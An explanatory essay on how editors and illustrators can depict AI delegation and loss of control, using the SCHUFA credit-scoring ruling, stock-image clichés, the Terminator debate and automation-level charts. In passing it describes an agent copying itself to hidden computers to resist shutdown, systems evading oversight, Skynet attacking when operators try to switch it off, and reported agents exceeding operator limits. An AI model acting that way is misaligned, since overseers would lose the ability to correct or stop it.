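# How to illustrate delegation of decisions to machines, loss of control and other abstract AI risks for a general audience

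## Why delegation and loss of control are hard to picture

Some harms from artificial intelligence are easy to show, such as a faked photograph or a crashed driverless car. Other risks are abstract. People and institutions hand decisions over to software, and some researchers fear that they could hand over so many, or hand them to such capable systems, that they could not regain control. Editors, teachers, campaigners and designers who want to explain this fear to a general audience, or to argue that it is exaggerated, have to find pictures for it.

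In one very ordinary case, a bank refused a German applicant a loan because of information from SCHUFA, an agency that rates how likely people are to repay. When she asked how the agency had calculated her score, it told her in general terms what data it used but withheld the rest as secret, according to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. A German court had told the CJEU that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", which Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, treats as the deciding fact. Bank employees may also have handled the application, but Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that this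 made no difference because they followed the score nearly every time.

A photographer could perhaps show the applicant with her letter, or an employee looking at a number on a screen. Both pictures would look the same if the employee had weighed the application herself and said no. It is only possible to see that the number determined the outcome by looking across hundreds of applications.

### Four terms, and one line between them

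Delegation means letting a machine's output determine a choice that a person or institution used to make. For example, a bank delegates lending decisions when it refuses nearly everyone with a low credit score.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as running programs or sending messages. An agent told to repair a website might read the code, change it, test it and publish the new version without anyone approving the steps.

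Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users wanted. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, gives a small example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

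Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. For example, an agent might copy itself onto computers its developer cannot find and keep working after the developer tries to shut it down.

Definitions of loss of control differ on how hard it must be to regain control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". But Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers does not necessarily require the loss to be irreversible. They propose three degrees, running from deviations that people can contain fairly easily, through great damage that they can contain with great difficulty, to permanent catastrophe. An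 illustrator should know which of these a client has in mind, because the widest definition includes events as minor as a bad week at a software company, while probably nothing that has happened so far meets the narrowest.

Whichever definition one uses, delegation alone is not loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. In the loan case, for example, the applicant sued, judges ruled, and the bank could stop using the score next month. But delegation can lead to loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe a passive kind, in which competition and trust push important decisions over to AI systems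 until the decisions are too complex or opaque for people to step in. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares the result to a power grid, which no country can switch off without immense cost.

Whether delegation is harmless or dangerous depends on what people could still do about it, which is hard to photograph or film. A bank that could give up its scoring software tomorrow looks the same as a bank that could no longer function without it, with the same counter and the same queue.

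### Software has no body

The score in the loan case is a calculation, and it exists wherever a copy of the program runs. A photograph of the computers would be accurate but nearly useless, since a rack of servers looks the same whether it is scoring borrowers or storing holiday photos. A portrait isn't possible either, because no person makes the calculation. This is one reason picture editors fall back on robots and glowing brains.

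Both writers and illustrators can fall into anthropomorphism, which means giving a machine human looks, feelings or intentions. This can mislead people about the source of the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that when a system plans or negotiates, people use words like ambition and resentment, which make the danger seem to depend on the machine coming to hate somebody. A badly specified goal, a careless institution, or a person misusing a system that works perfectly can each cause harm without any hatred in the machine. A picture of a scowling robot shows none of these causes.

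*Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* offers a better comparison. This online post, by a reader who finds the arguments about AI risk logical but feels nothing, likens them to an odourless gas. People cannot smell the fuel gas in their homes, so gas companies add a stench that people learn to fear. Perhaps illustrators of AI risk can do something similar. The comparison also shows what can go wrong, because the stench is present only when there is gas, while an editor can use a frightening picture whether or not there is a danger.

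### Delegation is a relation

Delegation is a relationship between parties, so a viewer has to see who defers to whom. Just as a portrait of a landlord doesn't show rent, a picture of software alone wouldn't show delegation, even if software had a body.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Susienka considers relationships that already carry duties, such as a judge's to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient. She argues that when software decides a sentence or a treatment, the person affected loses a human who understands what is at stake in their life and takes responsibility for the decision, even if human experts would have reached the same result. She also presents the opposing view that software could in time treat people more fairly than fallible humans do, in which case refusing to use it does them a disservice. Neither the loss nor the gain in fairness is visible. For example,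 COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, was meant to be one aid among others in American courts, but Susienka says that in practice it has often been used alone. A photograph of the courtroom would look the same in both cases.

Loss of control is also hard to picture at the scale of a country. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, describes people keeping their votes and formal authority while actual power moves to automated processes. The forecast is open to doubt, but if it came true, press photographs of parliament would look the same as before.

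A picture with one human and one machine also wrongly suggests that control is a single thing which one of them holds. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control comes in levels, and one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it. This seems to be true in the loan case, where the bank gets what it wants from the score (presumably fewer bad debts), while the applicant cannot even find out what to change. A drawing of a woman facing a computer leaves out the bank, so it cannot show this difference.

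### There is no decisive moment

News photographs depend on moments, such as a handshake or an explosion. In its *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, says that Hollywood shows loss of control happening overnight, with blinking red lights and a blackout, whereas its own researchers expect human oversight to erode gradually. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the process as "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". It begins with software that writes emails and does office chores. Later, markets and infrastructure come to depend on such systems, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), this can happen without any AI system seeking power or coordinating with another.

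Any single frame from this story shows a reasonable person saving half an hour. Putting a "before" next to an "after" doesn't solve the problem, because the viewer will assume that some event, such as a takeover, happened in between, when the argument is that there was no such event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent behind it and no single defining event, and illustrates it with a flowchart.

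Not every scenario is slow. Bengio and colleagues deal mostly with active loss of control, in which a system evades oversight or resists attempts to stop it, and they note that scenarios differ in how fast they unfold. An active escape might have a decisive moment, but it would probably appear as a line in a log file.

### The worst cases lie in the future

Loss of control has not happened, so there is nothing to photograph, and researchers disagree about whether it will. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and reached the verdict "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but much of it comes from artificial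 settings, not that the odds are low. They did not assess the passive route, in which people lose control by delegating decisions to machines.

An illustrator therefore has to invent an image. The obvious choice, a realistic scene of disaster, fails because it gives a definite shape to something experts dispute and shows an ending without its cause. A ruined city could equally illustrate an earthquake or a war. When a commenter under *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* suggested imagining a disaster film that stops before the hopeful ending, the writer replied that picturing the end state did little without an account of how superintelligence had led there. Such scenes also look like film stills, which could make the risk seem fictional. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* criticizes policy circles for already treating loss of control as close to science fiction,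 and Stix and colleagues worry that loose talk will entrench its reputation as a "remote, impalpable, and speculative threat".

### Psychological distance

Psychologists call this remoteness psychological distance, the sense that something is far away in time or place, is unlikely, or happens to other sorts of people. People tend to think of distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. Loss of control is remote in nearly all of these ways, while job losses from AI are not. This may partly explain why people in the surveys summarised in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) were more worried about their work than about human survival.

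Distant risks can be made to feel closer. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people wrote a story about their own lives after something had gone wrong, with an AI system suggesting the next few words whenever they paused. One experiment (1,007 people) was about science funding, and the story began with a 14-month wait to see a specialist, caused by cuts to medical training grants. The other (894 people) was about a cyberattack on satellites. For comparison, some participants read a story by an expert, and others used the same writing tool on an unrelated theme, such as meeting a celebrity.

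People who wrote about their own lives felt the risk was closer than readers did, by 0.36 and 0.38 of a standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). On science funding, the gain came mostly from people who had known little about the subject (0.55, against 0.16 for the rest). The effect on policy opinions was less consistent. Support for protecting satellites was 0.54 of a standard deviation higher among writers than readers, but the gap for science funding was 0.16, and on that topic writers did not differ reliably from people who had written about something unrelated.

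Neither subject was AI risk, and the material was text. The science-funding comparison is also only a rough match, because the readers got a story about a girl cured of cancer, not one about a late appointment. I would not assume the numbers hold for pictures.

 

The distinction between making a risk feel near and making people want something done about it still applies. Like the expert's story, a newspaper picture is limited because it shows every reader the same stranger.

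Familiar examples make delegation easier to picture, but the more familiar they are, the less they resemble the loss of control that worries people. For instance, a drawing of a machine refusing someone a loan is close to most people's lives, but it shows delegation that a court or a bank can still undo.

Loss of control has recently become easier to picture because illustrators now have real events to work from as well as forecasts. Between May and September 2026, developers of leading AI models disclosed a series of cases in which agents had exceeded the limits their operators approved. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examines 22 incident reports going back to January 2025.

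### The means available

Each kind of picture copes with some of these difficulties and is helpless before others.

- A stock image is a ready-made picture that agencies license for general use and editors often choose by keyword, so it has to suit many stories at once.
- A drawn sequence, such as a comic strip, puts several moments next to each other and can return to the same desk as the work on it changes hands.
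- A diagram gives up on appearances and draws parts and the links between them, which makes it the most direct way to show a relation.
- A chart turns quantities into lines or bars, and can make a slow change visible if somebody has measured it.
- A visual metaphor shows one thing in order to say something about another, for instance a leash to stand for control.
- A recording, such as a screen capture or a log, documents what a real system did.
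- A film can give the future a plot, though plots like a villain and a climax.
- A game lets players make the small, sensible decisions themselves and find out later what they have given away.

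## The usual pictures of AI and what they tell viewers

An editor who needs a picture of AI in a hurry will probably use a stock image. These images repeat the same few motifs: humanoid robots, glowing brains, falling code, blue light, and a human finger reaching for a metal one.

Even serious articles about AI risk are illustrated with robots. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, Muehlhauser (2014), who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how advanced AI could go wrong, suggested that the study of AI risk might be where climate science was in 1975, when a few scientists had put together an early case for human-caused warming. The World Economic Forum published his article with a Reuters photograph of a humanoid robot's hand working a switchboard at a trade fair in Hanover. The photograph is genuine, but a reader who saw only the picture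 would conclude that the threat is humanoid robots. *AI equals shiny humanoid robots*, a page on the AI Myths website about misconceptions of AI, calls this mistake "inappropriate placement of okay robot picture".

### What each motif implies

A humanoid robot looks as if it acts for its own reasons. Dihal and Duarte (2023), in *Better Images of AI*, a guide for people who choose or make pictures of AI, object that this hides the people who built the system and should answer for it. In the loan case, a robot behind the bank's counter would make the refusal look like the robot's decision. The picture would leave out both the bank, which chose to follow the score, and SCHUFA, which calculated it.

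The robot is also usually white. Cave and Dihal point out in *The Whiteness of AI* that this goes beyond the colour of the plastic, because the more lifelike the machine, the more Caucasian its features. Viewers notice this. In research they cite, Bartneck and colleagues tinted pictures of one robot to match the skin of Black and White people in stock photographs, then asked participants what race the robot was. Across the experiments, between 53 and 70 per cent named the race that matched the tint, and only 7 to 20 per cent chose "does not apply".

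Cave and Dihal accept that designers in mostly White surroundings may draw what they know, but think this doesn't explain enough. They think people in the English-speaking West associate intelligence, professional standing and power with White people, and so imagine machines with these qualities as White. Dihal told the University of Cambridge that the machines' whiteness is "a proxy for their status and potential". If she is right, a white robot in a picture about delegation also suggests that the machine outranks the person waiting for its answer. This interpretation would be hard to prove. Films also vary more than stock images do. Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), for instance, has robots of several ethnicities.

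Pictures of the Terminator, the killer android of the 1984 film and its sequels, give AI a motive and a weapon, so viewers see an enemy to fight. Dihal and Duarte object that androids with guns give people the wrong idea of what autonomous weapons look like.

Pictures of a glowing brain leave out the body but still suggest a mind. Maggie Mustaklem, a design researcher at Oxford interviewed in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, says that blue brains make people think machines already reason as humans do. Dihal and Duarte reject the brain partly because AI technologies are "highly specialised". That argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because a single agent can write a program, test it and send messages about it. But even if machines could do everything a brain can, the brain would be the wrong picture for delegation, because it shows ability. Delegation means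 giving a machine the authority to decide, and a bank can give that authority over its loans to a very simple program.

Falling columns of code come from the *Matrix* films, in which machines enslave humanity. Viewers who recognise the source think of that story, and the rest see symbols they cannot read. The code falls like rain, with no sign that anyone wrote it or is responsible for it.

Dihal and Duarte trace blue's link with technological progress back to the nineteenth century and say that the colour nudges people towards acceptance and resignation, so it is an odd choice for a warning. The usual alternative is red. In December 2020, the top result for war and artificial intelligence at Getty Images, a large picture agency, showed two robots and a drone in a red, ruined landscape. Both colours convey a feeling about AI but make no claim that viewers could dispute.

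The reaching hands come from Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*, on the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, where God is about to give Adam life. The European Commission put a version with a robot hand on the web page of its expert group on AI. Dihal and Duarte object that the motif presents AI as mysterious, its developers as gods and people as having no control. Versions also differ on whether the machine is the creator or the creation. Of 79 examples, nearly all from a Google image search, 53 have the machine's hand on the left, in Adam's place, and 26 have it on the right, in God's. The designers probably chose the side to suit the layout.

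Still, the picture of a human hand and a robot hand is the only one of the usual motifs that shows something passing between two parties, as a picture of delegation must. But it shows life being passed on instead of a decision, and nothing connects the human hand to an institution such as a bank, court or ministry.

The guide also advises against pictures of white men in suits. Dihal and Duarte say that such pictures leave out developers, data labellers and miners, and focus on power instead of on what AI does. This advice fits stories about control less well. If the question is who gave a decision away, someone with the power to do so belongs in the picture, even if that person wears a suit.

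### How common the robots are

Critics often say that robots dominate pictures of AI, and in some places they do. Cave and Dihal searched Google for "artificial intelligence" through an anonymous browser, so that their search history would not affect the results. They found stylised brains and circuits, and humanoid figures that were mostly white. *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, an article in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter critical of exaggerated claims about AI, counted humanoids or robots in 11 of the first 20 results on the stock site Shutterstock.

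Newspapers can look quite different. Six German national newspapers and magazines printed 818 pictures with articles on AI in two periods, the year 2019 and the twelve months from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. People made up 44 per cent of the things shown in the first period and 45 per cent in the second, usually because the picture showed someone from the story, such as a scientist or a manager. Robots fell from 16 per cent to 7, while computers rose from 9 to 13. In the later period only 8 per cent of the articles on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, came with a robot. (One picture can contain several things, so these are not shares of pictures. The later period had 67 robots in 668 pictures, or at most one picture in ten.)

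Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, studied pictures from AITopics, an online collection of AI news. They used software to sort the pictures into ten groups by visual similarity, then interpreted the groups as three frames, or angles from which a message presents an issue. The first frame shows lifelike machines and products, which may reduce the psychological distance between readers and AI. The second pairs human and machine as opposites. The third uses colours and symbols to stir feelings. Robots were the most common kind of picture in this collection, and they became more common between 2015 and 2019.

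These findings can all be true. A search for "artificial intelligence" returns pictures that somebody has connected with those words, and a portrait of a professor is more often connected with her name. Search engines also favour what influential sites already use, so, as Cave and Dihal explain, the results both reflect a popular motif and spread it further. The German figures cover only articles in serious national publications that had AI in the headline or subtitle. A publication like that can send a photographer to the professor's office, while a small website with a stock subscription will probably use a picture of a robot.

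The German figures are less reassuring for stories about risk, because articles that dealt with no particular technology often used pictures of robots to represent AI in general. An article about losing control of future systems is usually of this kind, and it may have no applicant, surgeon or inventor to photograph.

Image generators also seem to depict AI as humanoid. Soon after the release of Stable Diffusion in 2022, AI Snake Oil gave it four prompts about AI and produced 20 pictures from each. Over 90 per cent of the pictures for every prompt contained humanoids. Adding "in healthcare" or "in science" hardly helped, since only one picture in 20 related to the field. Describing a scene, such as a doctor looking at a medical scan on a computer, worked better. A likely cause of the humanoids is the stock photographs in the training data, which are so plentiful that some generated pictures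 have an agency's watermark.

The Reuters Institute's interviewer later asked ChatGPT to picture recent developments in AI and got a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens. That is only one picture, and the larger test is four years old, so they don't establish what image generators produce in 2026. Describing the scene instead of the concept is still sensible advice, including for human illustrators.

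### Guidance for choosing something better

Dihal and Duarte wrote their guide after a year-long study. In 2022 the project held four round tables with people who use pictures, including journalists, academics and marketers, and four workshops on making better pictures. More than 100 experts took part. The project also runs the Better Images of AI library, which opened in December 2021 and offers pictures that anyone may use for free.

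In place of the motifs they reject, they propose four criteria:

- Honesty means showing what a system can actually do, "and nothing more". An article on medical AI should not have a humanoid robot with a stethoscope, because no such machine exists.
- Humanity means showing that people make and use AI. This includes the workers who label data as well as software engineers.
- Necessity means asking whether the story needs a picture of AI at all. An article about AI in farming can show a farm.
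- Specificity means showing the kind of technology, or the effect, that the story is about.

The criteria are based on professionals' opinions rather than tests on readers, but they are useful for the loan case. A photographer following them would take the picture at the applicant's kitchen table to meet the criterion of necessity, and would include the score, perhaps as a number in a letter, to meet the criterion of specificity.

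The humanity criterion is harder to apply. A picture of an employee at a screen would meet it by showing a person working with AI, but would also suggest that she makes the decision, when in practice the score determines it. A journalism professor at one of the round tables said that "the human is always in the loop". Strictly, a human is in the loop only if a person must approve the machine's proposal before it takes effect, and in many systems that approval is either not required or a formality. An illustrator who adds a person to every picture because the guide recommends it may therefore depict a safeguard that does not exist.

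The library has gaps too. Mustaklem, who praises it, told the Reuters Institute that none of its pictures suited a healthcare client she was working for. She thinks the deeper problem is that a separate department picks the picture at the last minute. She would rather have the writer, who knows what the system does, suggest keywords or a direction.

People who cannot find a suitable picture of AI can make one from old paintings, photographs and prints that are free of copyright. *Archival Images of AI* (Flynn, Piet and colleagues, 2024), a playbook from the design group AIxDESIGN and the Netherlands Institute for Sound & Vision, shows how. *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI* (Smith, 2025) describes it as a 38-page document that builds on the Better Images principles. Three image-makers spent three months trying out its techniques, several of which need only presentation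 software.

In one collage, naval officers fit the helmet on a deep-sea diver whose face is a fragment of an abstract painting. The collage represents the "black box", a system whose workings nobody can see. Another picture shows the human labour behind AI without giving the machine a body. In it, a worker traces the outline of a cat by hand so that software can learn to recognise cats.

Flynn and colleagues cover harms including surveillance, deepfakes and environmental damage, but not loss of control. Their methods could still help illustrate it. They note that swapping one element of a familiar picture draws attention to that element. For example, the chairman in an old photograph of a board meeting could be replaced with a printout. The picture would show that the others now defer to the printout, and it would not look like a film still.

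### Honesty about things that have not happened

Taken literally, the honesty criterion rules out any picture of permanent loss of control. Dihal and Duarte explain it slightly more loosely, warning against extrapolating into "an unlikely future", which would leave room for a likely one. But they also call fears of AI overthrowing humans misplaced and count the idea that superintelligence is imminent among unrealistic expectations, so it is fairly clear that they would consider permanent loss of control unlikely.

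There is a good case for the strict reading. A picture has no equivalent of the word "might", so someone who scrolls past a realistic image of machines running a ministry may never reach the text explaining that it is a forecast. Dihal and Duarte argue that futuristic pictures also distract people from what AI is already doing to society and the environment. They add that people who do not understand what AI is cannot argue for how it should or should not affect them. Exaggeration can even help the companies that critics want to restrain, by making their products seem more powerful.

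Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, so an editor who rejects every picture of it as unlikely may appear neutral but has taken a side in that dispute.

A rule that pictures show only what AI can do now also makes some accurate stories nearly impossible to illustrate. If a government publishes a report on future risks, the news is a forecast, and a screenshot of today's chatbot misrepresents it. Flood maps also show forecasts, and people accept them as honest because the maps include their assumptions. Pictures of AI risks could work the same way. An obvious drawing, with a caption explaining whose forecast it shows, suggests much less strongly that the events are real than a photorealistic scene does.

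The AI systems of 2026 have changed which pictures the honesty criterion permits. When the guide came out, a picture of an AI system exceeding its operators' limits would have looked like science fiction. Developers have since disclosed such cases, so the same picture can now show a real event, provided it sticks to the details. The criterion now allows pictures of agents that take many steps without anyone approving each one, and it counts against pictures that put a reassuring human hand on the controls. It still excludes scenes of permanent catastrophe. Anyone who applies the criterion will have to keep checking it against current systems, and a picture library that does so should probably date every image.

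### The dispute over the Terminator

People who warn about AI risk have complained about the Terminator as loudly as people who think the risk exaggerated. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* objects to articles that come with "an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon" and suggest that robots will kill people because they have become conscious or evil. The institute is a non-profit organisation that campaigns on dangerous technologies. Hilden, in *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, quotes one of its directors, Emilia Javorsky, as saying that every early article about its work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". (The institute has not always avoided clichés itself. Its website has used the reaching hands.)

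Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers to warn of extinction from AI, said in 2018 that all sides were annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator on every article. A Facebook researcher took the opposite view of the risk, telling the BBC that an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was not going to happen. The article compared the Terminator films to *Jaws*, which gave people the wrong idea about sharks.

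skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the campaigners are wrong to disown the film. Their worry is that people may build an AI more powerful than themselves, and that it may not share their goals. That is also the plot. The standard reply is that the film's machines hate humanity, which real ones would not. But skluug went back to the dialogue and found no hatred in it. Skynet, the military computer system that starts the war, attacks because it sees all people as a threat, and in the second film it attacks when its operators try to switch it off. Researchers call the underlying idea instrumental convergence: almost any goal gives a system a reason to stop people from interfering.

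The comparison with the Terminator films has flaws, as skluug concedes. The time travel is absurd, the films give humans a roughly fair fight that they would not get against something far more intelligent, and other researchers expect AI to fail in different ways. But skluug considers it dishonest to deny the resemblance just because it sounds silly. Skluug also thinks the denial backfires, because an audience that hears "it is not like the Terminator" and then hears about machines killing everyone will wonder what it has misunderstood.

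Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, by the journalist Matthew Yglesias, defends less of the film. He thinks the risk lies with Skynet, whose nuclear attack happens offscreen, and not with Arnold Schwarzenegger's android. He quotes a line from the second film that is close to a definition of delegation: "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense." He also thinks the series gets the politics right. The heroes destroy one research programme but only delay Skynet, and he sees the same difficulty in real life, where rival armies will not stop such research while their opponents continue. The films irritate researchers who dismiss the risk, and Yglesias takes this as good evidence that they are useful for getting the public's attention. That evidence is rather weak, because a film can annoy experts without teaching anybody anything.

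Both defences are about the film's plot, whereas the complaints are mostly about its imagery. An editor who prints a still from the film shows readers the android with the gun and leaves out the funding bill that put a computer in charge of the bombers. Yglesias himself expects that most people remember the fights. A speaker who compares AI risk to the film can take a minute to explain which part she means, but readers see the picture at the top of an article without that explanation. Someone who wants to illustrate the analogy would do better to draw what the film only describes in dialogue, such as officers handing over the controls, or reaching for a plug that no longer switches anything off.

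### What climate photographs suggest

Climate campaigners had the same trouble with polar bears, melting ice and smokestacks. In 2016 the British charity Climate Outreach published the first results of Climate Visuals, a project that tested photographs on the public. Its researchers discussed pictures with groups in London and Berlin, then surveyed about 3,000 people in Britain, Germany and the United States about their reactions to the pictures.

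In the survey, where people reacted quickly, they tended to like pictures they understood at once, including clichés such as the polar bears. In the discussion groups, where people had time to think, the same clichés provoked cynicism and fatigue. Readers may respond similarly to a picture of a robot, recognizing in half a second that the article is about AI and then finding no reason to keep looking.

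The project drew seven principles from this work. It recommends showing real people instead of staged scenes, telling new stories instead of familiar ones, and showing causes at a large scale. It finds that pictures of climate impacts are emotionally powerful but may overwhelm viewers, and it recommends showing impacts that are local but still serious. It also advises being careful with pictures of protesters, which put off many viewers, and considering who the audience is.

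The advice on showing climate impacts is of little use for illustrating loss of control, because editors have thousands of photographs of real floods but none of that outcome. The advice to show local impacts does apply to delegation, since a person refused a loan by a machine can live in the reader's own town. The preference for real people also applies, as long as the picture does not suggest they have control they lack.

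The principle about scale may be the most useful. A photograph of one driver in one car tends to make viewers defensive, while a photograph of a jammed motorway shows them a system. Delegation also becomes visible only across many cases, so an illustrator could draw a wall of several hundred application forms, each marked with a score, with the same stamp under every low score.

The Climate Visuals method would also transfer to pictures of AI. Dihal and Duarte consulted people who choose and make pictures, while Climate Visuals also consulted viewers.

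## Drawing a decision as it passes from a person to a machine

Drawings show delegation better than photographs, which record only the people in the room. A drawing can include people who never meet, such as the applicant at home, the employee at the bank and the manager who bought the software, and connect them with arrows. The illustrator has to work out who does what before drawing the arrows.

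### The parts of a delegated decision

A delegated decision usually has five parts that an illustrator can draw. Leaving out any of them changes what the picture means, as the loan case shows:

- The case is the question that needs an answer, here one woman's application. Without it, viewers can't judge whether a machine ought to be answering, because filtering spam looks the same as refusing a loan.
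- The proposer puts forward an answer. SCHUFA's software did this by producing a score. Without the proposer, the refusal looks like the bank employee's own opinion.
- The approver puts the answer into effect, which was formally the bank's job. Without the approver, the software seems to rule by itself and the bank's responsibility disappears.
- The reverser can undo the result. The bank could reconsider, and a court could intervene. Without a reverser every refusal looks final, so a picture of delegation becomes a picture of lost control.
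- The bearer lives with the result. Without the applicant, the picture is about office efficiency.

One person can have several of these roles. A shopkeeper who lets a regular customer pay next week proposes the arrangement, approves it and can cancel it. Delegation divides the roles, so a before-and-after drawing could show one person in all three roles and then the same person in only one.

Reversing the decision is the hardest part to draw because it might never happen. The simplest solution is an arrow from the result back to the bank, but it may make appeals look easier than they are. If appeals take two years, or nobody has ever won one, the arrow needs a label with that information. A comic strip can show the process better by following the applicant through her complaint.

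In *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper on handing human decisions to machines, Braun (2019) suggests a further part, which is whoever chose to delegate. Researchers on delegation call this party the principal and the one who acts for it the agent. Braun complains that work on responsible AI concentrates on improving the software and assumes that somebody should use it. He would rather ask when, why and how people should delegate. An illustrator may therefore begin the story well before the applicant fills in her form, with managers in a meeting room agreeing to buy the scoring system.

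### Ten levels of automation

The best-known attempt to set out the stages between a human decision and a machine's comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. At the time, according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, people tended to think that a system was either automated or it wasn't. Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels instead. Applied to a loan officer, they run roughly as follows:

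1. The officer makes the decision, and the computer only carries it out.
2. The computer lists the options, such as a full loan, a smaller loan or a refusal.
3. The computer lists the options and suggests one.
4. The computer selects one option, and the officer chooses whether to act on it.
5. The computer selects an option and carries it out if the officer approves.
6. The computer selects an option and informs the officer in time for her to stop it.
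7. The computer does the whole job and then informs her.
8. The computer does the whole job and informs her only if she asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and informs her only if its program determines that she should know.
10. The computer also determines whether to do the job at all, and again whether to inform her.

The important step for an illustrator is between levels 5 and 6. The two would look nearly identical with the officer in her chair, but an empty chair is enough to show the difference. If she goes to lunch, the refusal letters pile up at level 5 until she comes back, while at level 6 they go out without her.

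Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in how much the officer finds out, since she no longer takes part in the decision. They are useful for stories about loss of control, because people can hardly correct something they don't know about. An illustrator could draw the same machine in all four pictures, with fewer papers reaching the officer's desk in each one.

*Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes one common criticism, that the levels give designers no guidance, and replies that they were never meant to in the 1978 report. The levels pose other problems for illustrators because they leave out the applicant and whoever chose the level. They also describe what the officer is allowed to do, which may differ from what she does. The bank in the loan case was officially at level 3 or 4, but in practice a low score determined the outcome.

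### The chart of driving automation

Many more people have seen the levels of driving automation that SAE International, an engineering association, publishes for cars. It first issued its chart in 2016 and later redrew it to make the levels clearer to consumers, according to its *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019). The chart has six columns, from level 0, where the car gives warnings or momentary help, to level 5, where it can drive itself in all conditions. The new version uses blue and green to separate the levels that need human supervision from those that don't, according to TruckingInfo's *SAE International clarifies levels of driving automation in new chart*.

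The next version, by SAE International (2021), defines each level by what the person in the driver's seat has to do. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both. Through level 2 the person is still driving and must supervise constantly, even with her feet off the pedals and her hands off the wheel. At level 3 the car drives itself in limited conditions, but she must take over when prompted. At level 4 the car still drives itself only in limited conditions, but she never has to take over. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign about these cars, keeps the same division between "you are driving" and "you are not driving".

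A photograph of a woman behind the wheel with her hands in her lap could show level 2 or level 3 driving automation. She is the driver at level 2, but at level 3 she becomes the driver only when the car signals her to take over. The chart needs words to make this difference clear. An illustrator drawing an office can likewise add a caption such as "she must approve each letter" or "she sees the letters on Friday".

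The chart is weakest at Level 3, where it shows who is supposed to take control but not whether that person can, for example if the driver has fallen asleep. Sheridan returned to the subject forty years after the undersea report, in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (2018). Slides from the University of Tsukuba that cite this critique raise the questions of what happens if the driver fails to respond to the request to take control, and whether it makes sense for the system to switch itself off after a set time anyway.

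Other critics object to the shape of the chart. In Technology and Society, social researchers who spent three years working with and interviewing developers of self-driving cars argue that the levels equate progress with more autonomy. They would rather discuss the conditions in which a car works, and where and for whom it would be useful. Any diagram with numbered steps has this problem. A reader who sees a bank at level 4 out of 10 may assume that it is moving toward 10 and is behind schedule.

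Consumers also have trouble with the middle levels. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* reports surveys that compared SAE's six levels with a simpler set written for the public. With both sets, people were best at telling the extremes apart. The paper therefore proposes just two words, "driving" and "riding". A newspaper graphic on delegation could also use two labels, perhaps "she decides" and "she finds out". Neither label fits the officer who could stop a letter but rarely does, so a story about her would need a third.

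### In, on or out of the loop

Diagrams of a human in, on or out of the loop are common in debates about weapons and have spread to AI in general. The loop is a circle of arrows in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out, and the result becomes new information.

With a human in the loop, the person sits on the circle, and the arrow from selection to action passes through her because nothing happens until she approves, as at level 5. With a human on the loop, the circle is complete without her, and she stands beside it with an arrow showing that she can interrupt, as at level 6. With a human out of the loop, no arrow leads from her to the circle, though she may get a report afterwards.

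These diagrams show clearly where a person approves a decision, but almost nothing about how reliable that approval is. The human figure looks the same whether she has an hour for each case or a second. People also tend to go along with a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that in a study of software that advises doctors, people who knew a moderate amount about AI relied on it too much, more than novices or experts did. Making people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance reduced the bias, but the diagram doesn't show whether they are accountable.

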